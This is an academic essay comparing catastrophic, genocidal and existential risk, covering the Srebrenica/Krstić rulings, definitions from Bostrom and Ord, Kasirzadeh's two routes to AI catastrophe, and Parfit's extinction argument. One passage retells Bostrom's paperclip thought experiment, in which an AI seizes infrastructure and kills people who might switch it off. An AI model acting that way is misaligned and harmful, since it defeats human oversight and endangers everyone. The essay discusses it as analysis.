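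Srebrenica's Muslims were a more significant part of the group than their 2.9% share suggests. They were the only Bosnian Muslims within reach of the forces that took the town. The enclave divided the territory from which Bosnian Serb leaders wanted to form a state, so its fall threatened the survival of Bosnia's Muslims more widely. The world had also promised to protect the town, so its destruction would show every Bosnian Muslim that nobody could keep them safe.

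Krstić's lawyers argued that the killers had targeted men of military age, who were a tiny part of all Bosnian Muslims. They said the trial judges had found a "substantial part" only by comparing the men with the town's Muslims, and then the town's Muslims with all Bosnian Muslims. The appeal judges answered that the relevant part was all 40,000 of the town's Muslims, and that the killing of the men was evidence of what the killers intended for the rest.

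This evidence was indirect, since no known statement by the army's leadership set out a plan to destroy the town's Muslims. The soldiers had not separated fighters from civilians, and the dead included boys, old men and some severely disabled people who could hardly have been a military threat. The men were about a fifth of the community, and because most were officially only missing, their wives could not remarry and have more children. Removing everyone else made it impossible for the community to form again. The judges accepted the forced removal as evidence of the killers' intent, although forced removal is not in itself an act of genocide. They inferred that some members of the army's main staff, who knew what the killings would do to the community, had meant to destroy it.

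The court found that Krstić knew of the plan and let its organisers use his troops and equipment, but that the evidence did not show he shared their aim. It therefore replaced his conviction with one for aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35. So a person can knowingly contribute substantially to the destruction of a group and still lack the specific intent to destroy it.

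Judge Shahabuddeen read the law more broadly. In *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, he agreed that the listed acts are physical or biological, but saw no reason why the intended destruction had to be. In his view, killing a people's priests and teachers so that the survivors will stop being a people is genocide, even if the killer is content to let the survivors live.

### The outcome reading and the intent reading

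"Genocidal risk" can mean any risk that a group is destroyed, whatever the cause (the outcome reading), or only the risk that someone destroys it on purpose (the intent reading).

The best argument for the outcome reading comes from the other two categories. An asteroid that could kill everyone is an existential risk although it has no intentions, and a dam that could destroy a town is a catastrophic risk even if everyone who built it meant well. If those two categories depend only on what could be lost, it would be odd to make genocidal risk depend on intent, since the loss to the group is the same either way.

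The outcome reading also covers dangers that a search for hostile intent would miss. In November 1918 a ship from New Zealand, the *Talune*, brought influenza to Western Samoa, where the New Zealand administrators let the passengers land. About a fifth of the population died within weeks. The governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. To act, he only had to see that a ship carrying influenza could kill a large part of the population, whether or not anyone hated the Samoans.

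Supporters of the intent reading can argue that people hear "genocidal" as an accusation, so applying it to a careless ship's captain accuses him of something he did not do. The word also becomes less useful as a warning about murderers if writers use it for accidents as well. The ICTY judges gave a similar reason for the law's strict requirements, which guard against convicting people of so grave a crime lightly.

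A better argument, I think, would be that intent changes how the danger behaves, but the ICTY judges did not need to make it.

Unlike a virus, killers look for survivors. They search cellars, watch borders and change their methods when one fails. A single flood or local epidemic poses little threat to a million people spread over twenty countries, but a determined enemy with lists of names might reach many of them. The remedies also differ, since quarantine stops influenza while arrests, peacekeepers and asylum stop killers.

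Srebrenica is a difficult case for the outcome reading. The massacre killed about 0.5% of Bosnia's Muslims. Judged by its result, it overturned a community but did not destroy a people or a substantial part of one, yet it is one of the clearest cases of genocide that any court has decided. Supporters of the outcome reading can reply that the risk in July 1995 was greater than the harm that occurred, because the men who did this in one enclave might have done it in others if they had been able to take them.

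### An epidemic and a language

The Sentinelese, who number perhaps 50 to 200, live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. They refuse contact with outsiders and probably have little immunity to common infections. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed there illegally to convert them. He wished them no harm, but if he had carried measles, the disease could have killed them all.

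His visit ran a genocidal risk on the outcome reading but not on the intent reading, and no court could have convicted him of genocide. Now suppose that a logging company sends crews into the forest of another isolated people. Its managers know that such contact has often killed half or more of a group, but they go ahead because the timber is valuable. They do not want anyone to die, so they also lack specific intent. A rule against risks too great to run should surely still apply to them, so the outcome reading gives a much better answer here. India has such a rule for North Sentinel. It forbids anyone to approach the island, whatever their reasons, partly to keep out disease.

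The second case is harder for it. On the Isle of Man, between Britain and Ireland, parents gradually stopped speaking Manx to their children, largely because English offered better prospects. Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of the old community, died in 1974, aged 97. Nobody killed the Manx speakers, and their descendants still live on the island, where some have since revived the language.

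A linguistic group exists only as long as people speak its language. Taken literally, the outcome reading therefore implies that a group was destroyed and that each parent who chose English contributed a little to a genocidal risk. This conclusion cannot be right, because the 1992 Declaration protects such choices. Article 3 says that people must not be disadvantaged for choosing not to belong to a minority. The intent reading avoids the problem because the parents did not intend to destroy the group.

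Suppose a government bans a language to end its speakers' existence as a group, and succeeds without killing anyone. Lemkin would have called this genocide. Under the Convention, it is genocide only if the government also commits one of the five listed acts, such as forcibly transferring the group's children to another group. The government's intent is clear, so the disagreement must be about what "destroy" means.

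The outcome reading therefore works best with the law's narrow meaning of destruction, under which a group is destroyed when its members die, cannot have children or lose their children to others. This meaning covers the epidemic but not the end of Manx. The drawback is that it also excludes the ban on a language, which may be a grave wrong. Anyone who thinks the ban should count can use Lemkin's broader meaning, but will then need intent, or at least coercion, to distinguish the ban from what happened on the Isle of Man.

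### Assessing the risk in practice

People who assess genocide risk professionally mostly follow the intent reading. The UN Office of the Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide (OSAPG) earlier used its *Analysis Framework* (2010), which had eight unranked categories of factors. In 2014 the UN replaced it with the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, which also covers crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Secretary-General sent the new framework to the General Assembly and the Security Council with a letter (United Nations, 2016), describing it as a tool for assessing the risk of such crimes worldwide.

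The Framework has 14 risk factors. Eight are common to all the crimes:

- armed conflict or other instability;
- a record of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law;
- weak state structures;
- motives or incentives;
- the capacity to commit the crimes;
- the absence of anything that would restrain them;
- enabling circumstances or preparations;
- triggers, such as a coup or a disputed election.

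Two more are specific to genocide: tensions between groups or patterns of discrimination against a protected group, and signs of an intent to destroy such a group. The remaining four concern the other crimes. For each factor, the Framework lists indicators an analyst can look for, such as hate speech on the radio or stockpiling of weapons.

Suppose a country has had a coup, its army has killed civilians before, and a new law bars one religious minority from public jobs. An analyst would record instability, past violations and discrimination. If officials then begin to register the minority's addresses and a minister calls its members vermin, the analyst would add signs of preparation and perhaps of intent. The analyst judges the risk by how many factors are present, how serious they are and whether they are getting worse, without adding up a score or requiring every factor to be present.

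Burning a library is not genocide in law, but it may be evidence of what the people who burned it plan to do next. Cultural Heritage Lawyer's *Destruction of Heritage Flagged as Risk Factor Related to Atrocity Crimes* points out that the Framework includes several threats to cultural and religious heritage among its warning signs.

The Framework's long list of risk factors will produce many false alarms, because many countries have weak institutions, old grievances and discrimination for decades without a genocide. The Framework also gives no probabilities, so it is hard to compare countries or to say whether a risk has fallen below some threshold. Statistical models do better at this. The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, estimates each country's chance of a new mass killing of at least 1,000 civilians, but it does not estimate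 whether a whole group could be destroyed.

Neither method would identify the Sentinelese as at risk, because no army threatens them and no minister is inciting hatred against them. To find groups in their position, an analyst would have to ask how many members a group has, whether they all live in one place, which diseases they have been exposed to, and who is likely to visit.

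## Existential risk: extinction and permanent loss

Unlike the Sentinelese, humanity has more than eight billion members spread around the world, so very few dangers could kill everyone. Those few are existential risks by any definition. The most widely used definitions also include risks other than extinction, such as a world government that oppresses everyone and can never be removed.

### Bostrom's grid and his two definitions

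The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope and intensity. Bostrom later called intensity "severity". The paper's grid was simpler than the later one that Grey and Segerie reprint, and it included an example for every cell except the last.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A thief steals your car | A fatal car crash |
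| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so a terminal harm need not be fatal. Bostrom's examples for one person include permanent brain damage and a life sentence in prison. At the local level, he lists both genocide and permanent enslavement.

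An existential risk is global and terminal. Its bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", where potential means roughly the good futures that this life could otherwise have had. The risk can exist even if the danger later proves imaginary. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time.

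A loss short of extinction is existential only if it is permanent. Bostrom therefore classed a Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that it might be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and put planetary-scale violence in a lesser class. Bostrom did say that an endurable risk can be very serious and need not be acceptable. But the objection is understandable, because he also wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Black Death and both world wars were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

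Later versions of the grid extended scope to cover time. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) discusses the 2008 version, in which an existential risk affects the present generation and every generation that could follow. A disaster that crushed everyone alive but let their grandchildren recover would therefore not qualify.

Bostrom revised the definition in 2013, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote the new version in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field. Under this definition, an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes extinction in the remote future, when life has used up all the energy within its reach. "Desirable" is more contentious, because someone has to decide which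 developments are desirable.

Besides extinction, Bostrom listed three ways in which humanity could lose its potential. He described them in terms of technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature:

- humanity never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses again and again, or stops advancing;
- humanity reaches maturity in a form with flaws that nobody can put right;
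- humanity reaches maturity but comes to ruin before it has made much use of it.

Stagnation is the least familiar of these outcomes. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that took over the world, stopped technological progress and used advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. His literary example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most citizens are comfortable and believe they are happy. Progress could also end without a tyrant, since many past societies stagnated for long periods.

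### A dictatorship without deaths

The philosopher Toby Ord credits Bostrom with the term in the University of Oxford interview *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, but uses a shorter definition himself. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says this potential could be lost through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form".

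Ord writes about humanity, whereas Bostrom writes about intelligent life. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord explaining that he does not mean to exclude animals or any successors to *Homo sapiens*. He says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

Suppose a dictator takes over the whole world without killing anyone and makes the regime impossible to overthrow. People live to old age, generation after generation, but are not allowed to choose their work, their religion or their rulers. This is an existential catastrophe on Ord's and Bostrom's definitions if life under the regime is bad enough and the regime lasts, but not on a narrower definition that counts only extinction.

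| Outcome | Extinction only | Ord | Bostrom (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, with no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and the survivors never rebuild it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bloodless world dictatorship lasts for ever | No | Yes | Yes |
| A contented world never advances again | No | Depends on what "potential" includes | Yes |
| A world dictatorship falls after ten years | No | No | No |
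| Humans die out but leave successors with good lives | Yes | Probably not | No |

The last row shows that the wide definitions do more than add to the narrow one. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom is not chiefly concerned with *Homo sapiens*. He has even suggested that permanently ruling out any deep change in human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

The choice of definition also affects what a probability means. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and according to Cremer and Kemp the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. If, for illustration, half of Ord's figure came from collapse and dystopia, the chance of extinction would be one in twelve. The U.S. Act of 2022 uses the narrow definition, so a federal assessment of existential risk could leave out permanent tyranny.

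The choice of definition also affects how we judge policies. Bostrom has argued that extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing may be necessary to stop people from using technologies that could end civilisation. The case for such a system is fairly simple on the narrow definition, because the system could prevent extinction. On a wide definition, it could also create an existential risk, since a future dictator might take it over. The wide definition is better for judging this policy because planners who use it have to compare the two dangers directly.

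Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so a permanent ban on a dangerous technology could itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity could never reach technological maturity without it. Anyone who wanted to forbid all existential risks might then have to forbid both the technology and the ban.

The three-part scheme fits the narrow definition more easily, because the destruction of humanity is the natural next category after the destruction of a community and of a people. It seems odd to put a bloodless dictatorship over the whole world in the worst category if the same dictatorship over one province belongs to none. Supporters of the wide definition can answer that people may escape from a province, or outsiders may free it, while under a world dictatorship there is nowhere to escape to and nobody outside to help. An unrecoverable collapse fits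 the scheme better than a world dictatorship does, because a community can also end while some of its members are still alive.

### Rebuilding after a collapse

On the wide definitions, a collapse is existential if the survivors could never rebuild. To stay alive long enough to rebuild, they would need enough people within reach of one another to have healthy children, and land, seed and weather fit for growing food. A nuclear winter could make the weather unfit for crops for years.

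Low numbers alone would not permanently prevent recovery. If 10,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, the population would reach eight billion in about 1,400 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to pre-industrial growth rates, it would take about 13,600 years. That is longer than the history of farming, but short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

An industrial society also needs energy, materials and knowledge. Bostrom warned that people may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, so survivors could find it harder to industrialize than our ancestors did. But ruined cities would contain a lot of refined steel and copper, and surviving records could spare people centuries of trial and error. Those records would help only people who could read them and had the tools to apply them, such as a machine shop for building a turbine.

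Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that civilisation would recover from a global collapse, because one has never happened. Local disasters are poor evidence because help usually comes from outside. After the Chernobyl accident, for example, the Soviet state built a new city, Slavutych, for people evacuated from Pripyat.

Our survival so far is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems because, as Bostrom argued, people can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however unlikely that was. Even if life died out early on most planets where it arose, any observers would still look back on a history of survival.

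Analysts can split recovery into steps and estimate each one, but small disagreements then multiply. Suppose that recovery takes five steps, each with the same chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded:

chance of recovery = (chance of success at each step)⁵

Someone who gives each of five steps a 90% chance gets 59% for all five together, while someone who gives each step 60% gets about 8%. The two may differ only in temperament, and no experiment could settle which of them is right. Beard (2020) reviewed the methods for quantifying existential risk and found that people in the field still often rely on claims from poor uses of those methods, even where better ones exist.

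Even a perfect estimate would not settle what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. She also asks whether, if we judge by the prospects, we should look at lost potential or at lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

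Suppose a good future was certain before the collapse, the survivors have a one-in-ten chance of regaining it, and every other future is worth nothing. Humanity has arguably kept some of its potential, because a good future is still possible. But the expected value of its future has fallen by nine-tenths, which would be an existential catastrophe under another definition that Cremer and Kemp quote, the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". If the survivors do regain a good future, anyone who judges by results will say that no existential catastrophe happened.

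### Sudden and gradual routes

Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that add up to something very bad. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this overlooks a slower route to catastrophe. Under her decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from possible abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

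Her example of the decisive route is a thought experiment of Bostrom's. Someone tells an AI far more intelligent than any human to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes control of computers, factories and power supplies to make more paperclips, and each gain makes the next one easier. It kills people because they might switch it off, or because it can use the material in their bodies.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Markets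 crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The earlier damage matters more than the cyberattack, although the attack looks rather like a decisive event. A society with sound institutions might have restored the power and recovered from the same attack. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different precautions for each route. She suggests central control of the most advanced AI to guard against the decisive route, as with nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative route, she wants many bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do.

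Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to be global, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since the world economy was growing again by 2021. On the narrow definition, the hypothesis would also need a reason to think that the wars would kill everyone.

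She also considers whether the accumulative route is too complicated to predict. She thinks the complexity is realistic and should lead researchers to look for critical thresholds and early warning signs, but acknowledges that they still have to develop and test the models. Until they do, regulators will struggle to tell a run of bad years from an approaching collapse.

### Whose potential?

Anyone who says that humanity has lost its potential needs some idea of what its future should have been. In a critique first published as a working paper in December 2021, Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual idea belongs to a small and influential group. They call it the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in going beyond human biology, perhaps to immortality. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, which favours a future with enormous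 numbers of happy beings. Strong longtermists think that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view may still be true, but they think it is dangerous to base the study of everyone's survival on one.

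Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. On Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Most people would presumably call such a world a success.

Many people alive today would like to live long enough to enjoy a transformed future. Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper that if we give their wishes special weight in deciding what is "desirable", then even a smooth transition to that future in eighty years counts as a major existential risk, because nearly all of them will have died by then. He left open whether to give their wishes this weight. But if that choice can turn an eighty-year delay into an existential risk, the definition depends very heavily on values.

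Cremer and Kemp propose to separate four subjects:

- extinction ethics, which asks how good or bad human extinction would be;
- existential ethics, which asks what forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future;
- the study of catastrophic risks, which looks for the causes of global catastrophes and their probability;
- the study of extinction risks, which asks what makes human extinction more likely.

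A virologist would then not need to take a view on immortality or the settlement of space to estimate the chance that an engineered virus would kill everyone. People could also work together to prevent extinction while disagreeing about why it would be bad. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

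Ord had already partly defended the wide definition in his book. According to Cremer and Kemp, he leaves the content of "potential" open and means the entire set of possible futures. He thinks humanity should first reduce existential risks to a minimum, a condition he calls existential security, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. This seems sensible for people who do not yet know what is best, since extinction, permanent collapse and permanent tyranny would all deprive them of the choice.

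Cremer and Kemp reply that we must first decide which futures count as dystopias before we can protect ourselves against them, since nobody wants to keep the option of an eternal dictatorship open. They add that reaching safety also involves choices between values, such as how much surveillance to accept. They concede that some futures would appeal to almost nobody, and that an event such as an asteroid strike could rule out many plausibly good ones.

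This concession helps the wide definition more with tyranny than with stagnation. People with very different values can agree that an eternal, brutal dictatorship would be terrible, but they need not agree that a peaceful world without new inventions would be a disaster. Collapse is a harder case. Cremer and Kemp ask why a future without industry should be abhorrent to people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality. Supporters of the wide definition could reply that many children died before modern medicine, though that reply also depends on a judgement about what makes a future good.

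The narrow definition still depends on values, since someone has to decide that extinction deserves more attention than, say, a century of famine. But it is much clearer what would count as extinction. Forecasters could avoid most of the confusion by giving separate probabilities for extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny.

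## How the three categories overlap and differ

A town is smaller than a people, and a people is smaller than humanity, so the three categories look like a ladder. On a real ladder, anything that reached a higher rung would also have passed the lower ones:

existential ⇒ genocidal ⇒ catastrophic

Writers on AI often treat existential risk as a more severe level of catastrophic risk, with no genocidal category between them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. This is consistent because both terms concern the whole world. But when catastrophic risk is defined by harm to a community and genocidal risk by harm to a people, an existential risk need not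 be genocidal, and a genocidal risk need not be catastrophic.

### Five invented cases

The cases assume a world population of 8.3 billion.

- **The city.** A comet fragment kills all one million inhabitants of a port. Of these, 400,000 belong to a people of 40 million, 350,000 to a people of 20 million and 250,000 to a people of 10 million, so no people loses more than 2.5% of its members.
- **The valley.** A militia kills all 3,000 members of a people with its own language, who live in a single valley, because it wants to be rid of them.
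- **The pandemic.** A natural virus kills every second person in every country. Every large people survives at half its former size.
- **The laboratory accident.** An engineered virus escapes and kills everyone, though nobody meant any harm.
- **The tyranny.** A world government that nobody can ever remove takes power without killing anyone or driving anyone from home.

The table uses the law's narrow meaning of "destroy", so the loss of a language alone does not count.

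| Case | Deaths | Share of humanity | Catastrophic | Genocidal, outcome reading | Genocidal, intent reading | Existential, extinction only | Existential, wide definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 million | 0.01% | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Valley | 3,000 | 0.00004% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pandemic | 4.15 billion | 50% | Yes | Yes, as worded | No | No | No, if survivors can rebuild |
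| Laboratory accident | 8.3 billion | 100% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tyranny | 0 | 0% | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The tyranny is existential under the wide definitions of Bostrom and Ord, even though it has not ended a community or destroyed a people. The laboratory accident is existential but not genocidal if genocide requires intent. A genocidal event also need not be catastrophic. Suppose killers murder all 30,000 members of a religious minority who live as single families of five in 6,000 different towns. The group is destroyed, but each town loses only one family and survives as a community.

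The three categories come closer to forming a ladder if "existential" means only extinction. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest that it might be best to separate extinction risk from existential risk. If the categories are judged by outcome, extinction then includes both of the others, since it leaves no communities and no peoples. But neither genocidal nor catastrophic risk includes the other, because the comet destroyed a city without destroying a people, and the murder of the 30,000 destroyed a people without destroying a city.

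Whether the city's destruction counts as genocidal depends on who lived there. If a church of 9,000 members had no congregation anywhere else, the comet would have destroyed a religious group, and the case would be genocidal on the outcome reading. The case might also be genocidal for one of the larger peoples, even at a loss of 2.5%. The judges in the Krstić case treated the 2.9% of Bosnia's Muslims who lived in Srebrenica as a substantial part of the group, because of the town's importance to the rest. The people killed in the city might likewise count as a substantial part of one of the three peoples if all its schools and printing presses were there.

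The 3,000 deaths in the valley massacre barely change the global death count. About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day, or roughly 3,000 every 25 minutes.

The words "in substantial part" are hard to apply to the pandemic. Half of a people is surely a substantial part of it, so on the outcome reading the virus is genocidal towards every people on Earth, even though the French, the Tamils and the Yoruba would all survive as peoples. Courts apply this test to what a perpetrator intends. A definition based only on results would work better with the test used for communities, which is whether the remaining members can carry on the group. The pandemic would then be genocidal only towards some very small peoples, but it would still overturn many villages, as the Black Death did. It would leave 4.15 billion people, roughly the world population of 1976, and at 1% growth a year the population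 would recover in about 70 years. So half of humanity can die without an existential catastrophe on the narrow definition, and probably on the wide ones as well.

Deliberately causing human extinction is not necessarily genocide in law. Someone who releases a virus to kill all humans intends to kill every member of every people, but arguably not because they belong to that people. If he designs the virus to target one people and it then spreads to everyone, his act carries an existential risk as well as a genocidal risk on both readings.

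The tyranny cannot be ranked among the other cases by its death toll. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that existential catastrophe is a family of outcomes rather than a linear scale of damage. They describe a state of the world by three things, which need not share a unit: whether humans survive, how much civilisation can still do, and how much say people have over their future.

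*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round expert survey, puts different harms on one five-point scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. According to a footnote, these may not be equivalent, and lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

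### If only the number of persons matters

The cases show that the categories differ, but not that the difference matters. Some people will say that all that matters is how many people are harmed and how badly. On this view, the comet is about 333 times as bad as the massacre, and a rescuer who can prevent only one of them should save the city. That choice is hard to disagree with, and the view has the merit of counting every person equally, whatever language they speak.

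The philosopher John Taurek denied even that numbers count. He imagined that we could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the second stranger could choose, he would be permitted to save his own arm. Taurek claimed that our duties must be the same as this stranger's, and concluded that we have no duty to save the life. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Derek Parfit (1978) asks whether some difference between the stranger and us could mean that our duties differ. An obvious difference is that the arm is his. He may be allowed to protect his own body even when this is worse for others, but we have no such excuse.

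A more serious objection to counting only individual lives arises when the numbers are equal. Suppose landslides threaten two valleys of 3,000 residents each, and there is only one rescue team. One valley holds every living member of one people, while the residents of the other belong to a nation of 40 million. Someone who counts only lives has no reason to choose one valley over the other, but many of us would send the team to the valley where a whole people could disappear.

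A mother in the other valley could fairly reply by asking why her child should die because 40 million others speak the same language. Defenders of groups can say that her child counts just as much, and that the survival of a people is an extra reason that breaks the tie. But if that reason has any weight, it should sometimes also outweigh a small difference in numbers. Defenders then have to say whether it would justify leaving 3,001 people to die in order to save the 3,000, or leaving 3,300. If they say it would, they accept that some people may die so that a group can continue. Otherwise they agree with the person who only counts lives, except when the numbers are exactly equal.

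### Parfit's comparison: 99% and 100%

The same view has a surprising consequence for extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. At today's population, the step from peace to 99% adds about 8.2 billion deaths, and the step from 99% to 100% adds 83 million. Parfit believed most people would consider the first step greater, though he cited no survey. He thought the second step was "very much greater".

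His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were scaled to a day, civilisation, taken to be 10,000 years old, would have lasted 0.86 seconds so far. A war that killed everyone would end this history, which survivors might otherwise resume.

Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness of everyone who could have lived. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness and much more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements humanity had not yet reached. Both groups have to assume that the surviving 1%, about as many people as live in Germany, could eventually rebuild. If they could not, a war that killed 99% of people would itself be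 an existential catastrophe on the wide definitions, and the further step to killing everyone would matter much less.

Estimates of the size of the loss differ enormously. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that the 100% war would be something like a million times worse than the 99% war. He also cites the judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That is about $94,000 for each of the 6.4 billion people then alive. If the cost were the sum of those shares, the first 99% of deaths would cost $594 trillion and the last 1% would cost $6 trillion, which is the ranking Parfit rejected.

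The main objection to Parfit is that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who are never born miss nothing, so their absence harms nobody. On this "person-affecting" view, the last step is bad mainly because of the 83 million deaths.

Parfit's reply relies on his Non-Identity Problem, which *The Further Future* illustrates with an energy policy. The policy is safe for two centuries and makes life somewhat more comfortable, but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Over two centuries, the choice of policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them, yet choosing it seems clearly wrong. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about the quality and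 quantity of the lives people live, whoever those people turn out to be.

This is a good argument against a purely person-affecting ethics, but it does not establish Parfit's ranking. The energy policy has actual victims, whereas extinction leaves no later generation to suffer. We could hold that future people should have good lives, whoever they are, and still see no loss if there are no future people. To reach Parfit's conclusion on utilitarian grounds, we have to treat additional happy lives as a gain. But if we simply add up the value of lives, a world of ten billion excellent lives ranks below a world with vastly more people whose lives are much worse, as Kitcher (2000) explains in *Parfit's Puzzle*. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted that he had not found a theory that avoids it and also solves the Non-Identity Problem. The appeal to science, art and justice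 does not depend on adding up lives, but its supporters have to explain why an unpainted picture is a loss when there is nobody to miss it.

Future generations also complicate the choice between tyranny and extinction. During the Cold War, people argued over whether it was better to be "red", under communist rule, or dead. McMahan (1986) objected that this question was too narrow a basis for judging nuclear deterrence, partly because it left out the effects of a war on future generations. Endless generations under a permanent tyranny may be much better than no future generations if their lives are still worth living, and much worse if their lives are worse than not existing. So two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes and still differ greatly in value.

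The 99% war might also end thousands of peoples for good, even if humanity later recovered all its happiness and science. Neither of Parfit's two grounds gives much weight to this loss. About half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. If the deaths were random, a language with 10,000 speakers would have about 100 left, many of them probably cut off from one another.

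### Genocide as social death

In *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), the philosopher Claudia Card explains why the end of a people might be a distinct kind of loss. She starts by asking what a separate crime of genocide adds when murder, rape, torture and deportation are already crimes.

Her answer is the loss of what she calls social vitality. People's relationships with family, neighbours, ancestors and descendants give them an identity and make their lives meaningful. Someone who loses nearly all of these relationships is "socially dead", a term the sociologist Orlando Patterson used for slaves. Nazi decrees made German Jews stateless and drove them out of schools and livelihoods, and guards separated them from their families on arrival at the camps. Many were therefore socially dead before the Nazis killed them.

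Card says that individuals suffer this harm because they belong to the group, so her argument does not require a people to have any value beyond its members. Someone who counts only harm to persons could accept it, provided they count harms other than death. She thinks the harm is ethically distinct. She also questions the assumption that it is no worse than the harm of other mass murders, but does not claim that it is worse.

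Card's main opponent is the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who argued that American slavery cut slaves off from their ancestors' culture, while the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from Judaism, because its central traditions survived. If so, the loss of culture can hardly be what makes genocide distinctive, since the Holocaust is the clearest case of genocide. Card replies that we should ask whether the victims themselves could stay connected to those traditions, which means taking part in them and not only remembering them. That requires a family or a community, and many survivors had lost their entire families and villages. Some hidden children grew up as Christians and learned of their Jewish origins late or never.

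This is convincing for survivors, but less so for people who died at once. Nazi mobile killing units slaughtered whole villages without warning. Card says that these victims suffered a sudden social death before the physical one, and that the murders were part of a larger plan to end Judaism. But when people are killed within the hour, it is hard to see how social death adds much to the loss of their lives. The same problem arises in the invented valley, where no one survives to suffer social death.

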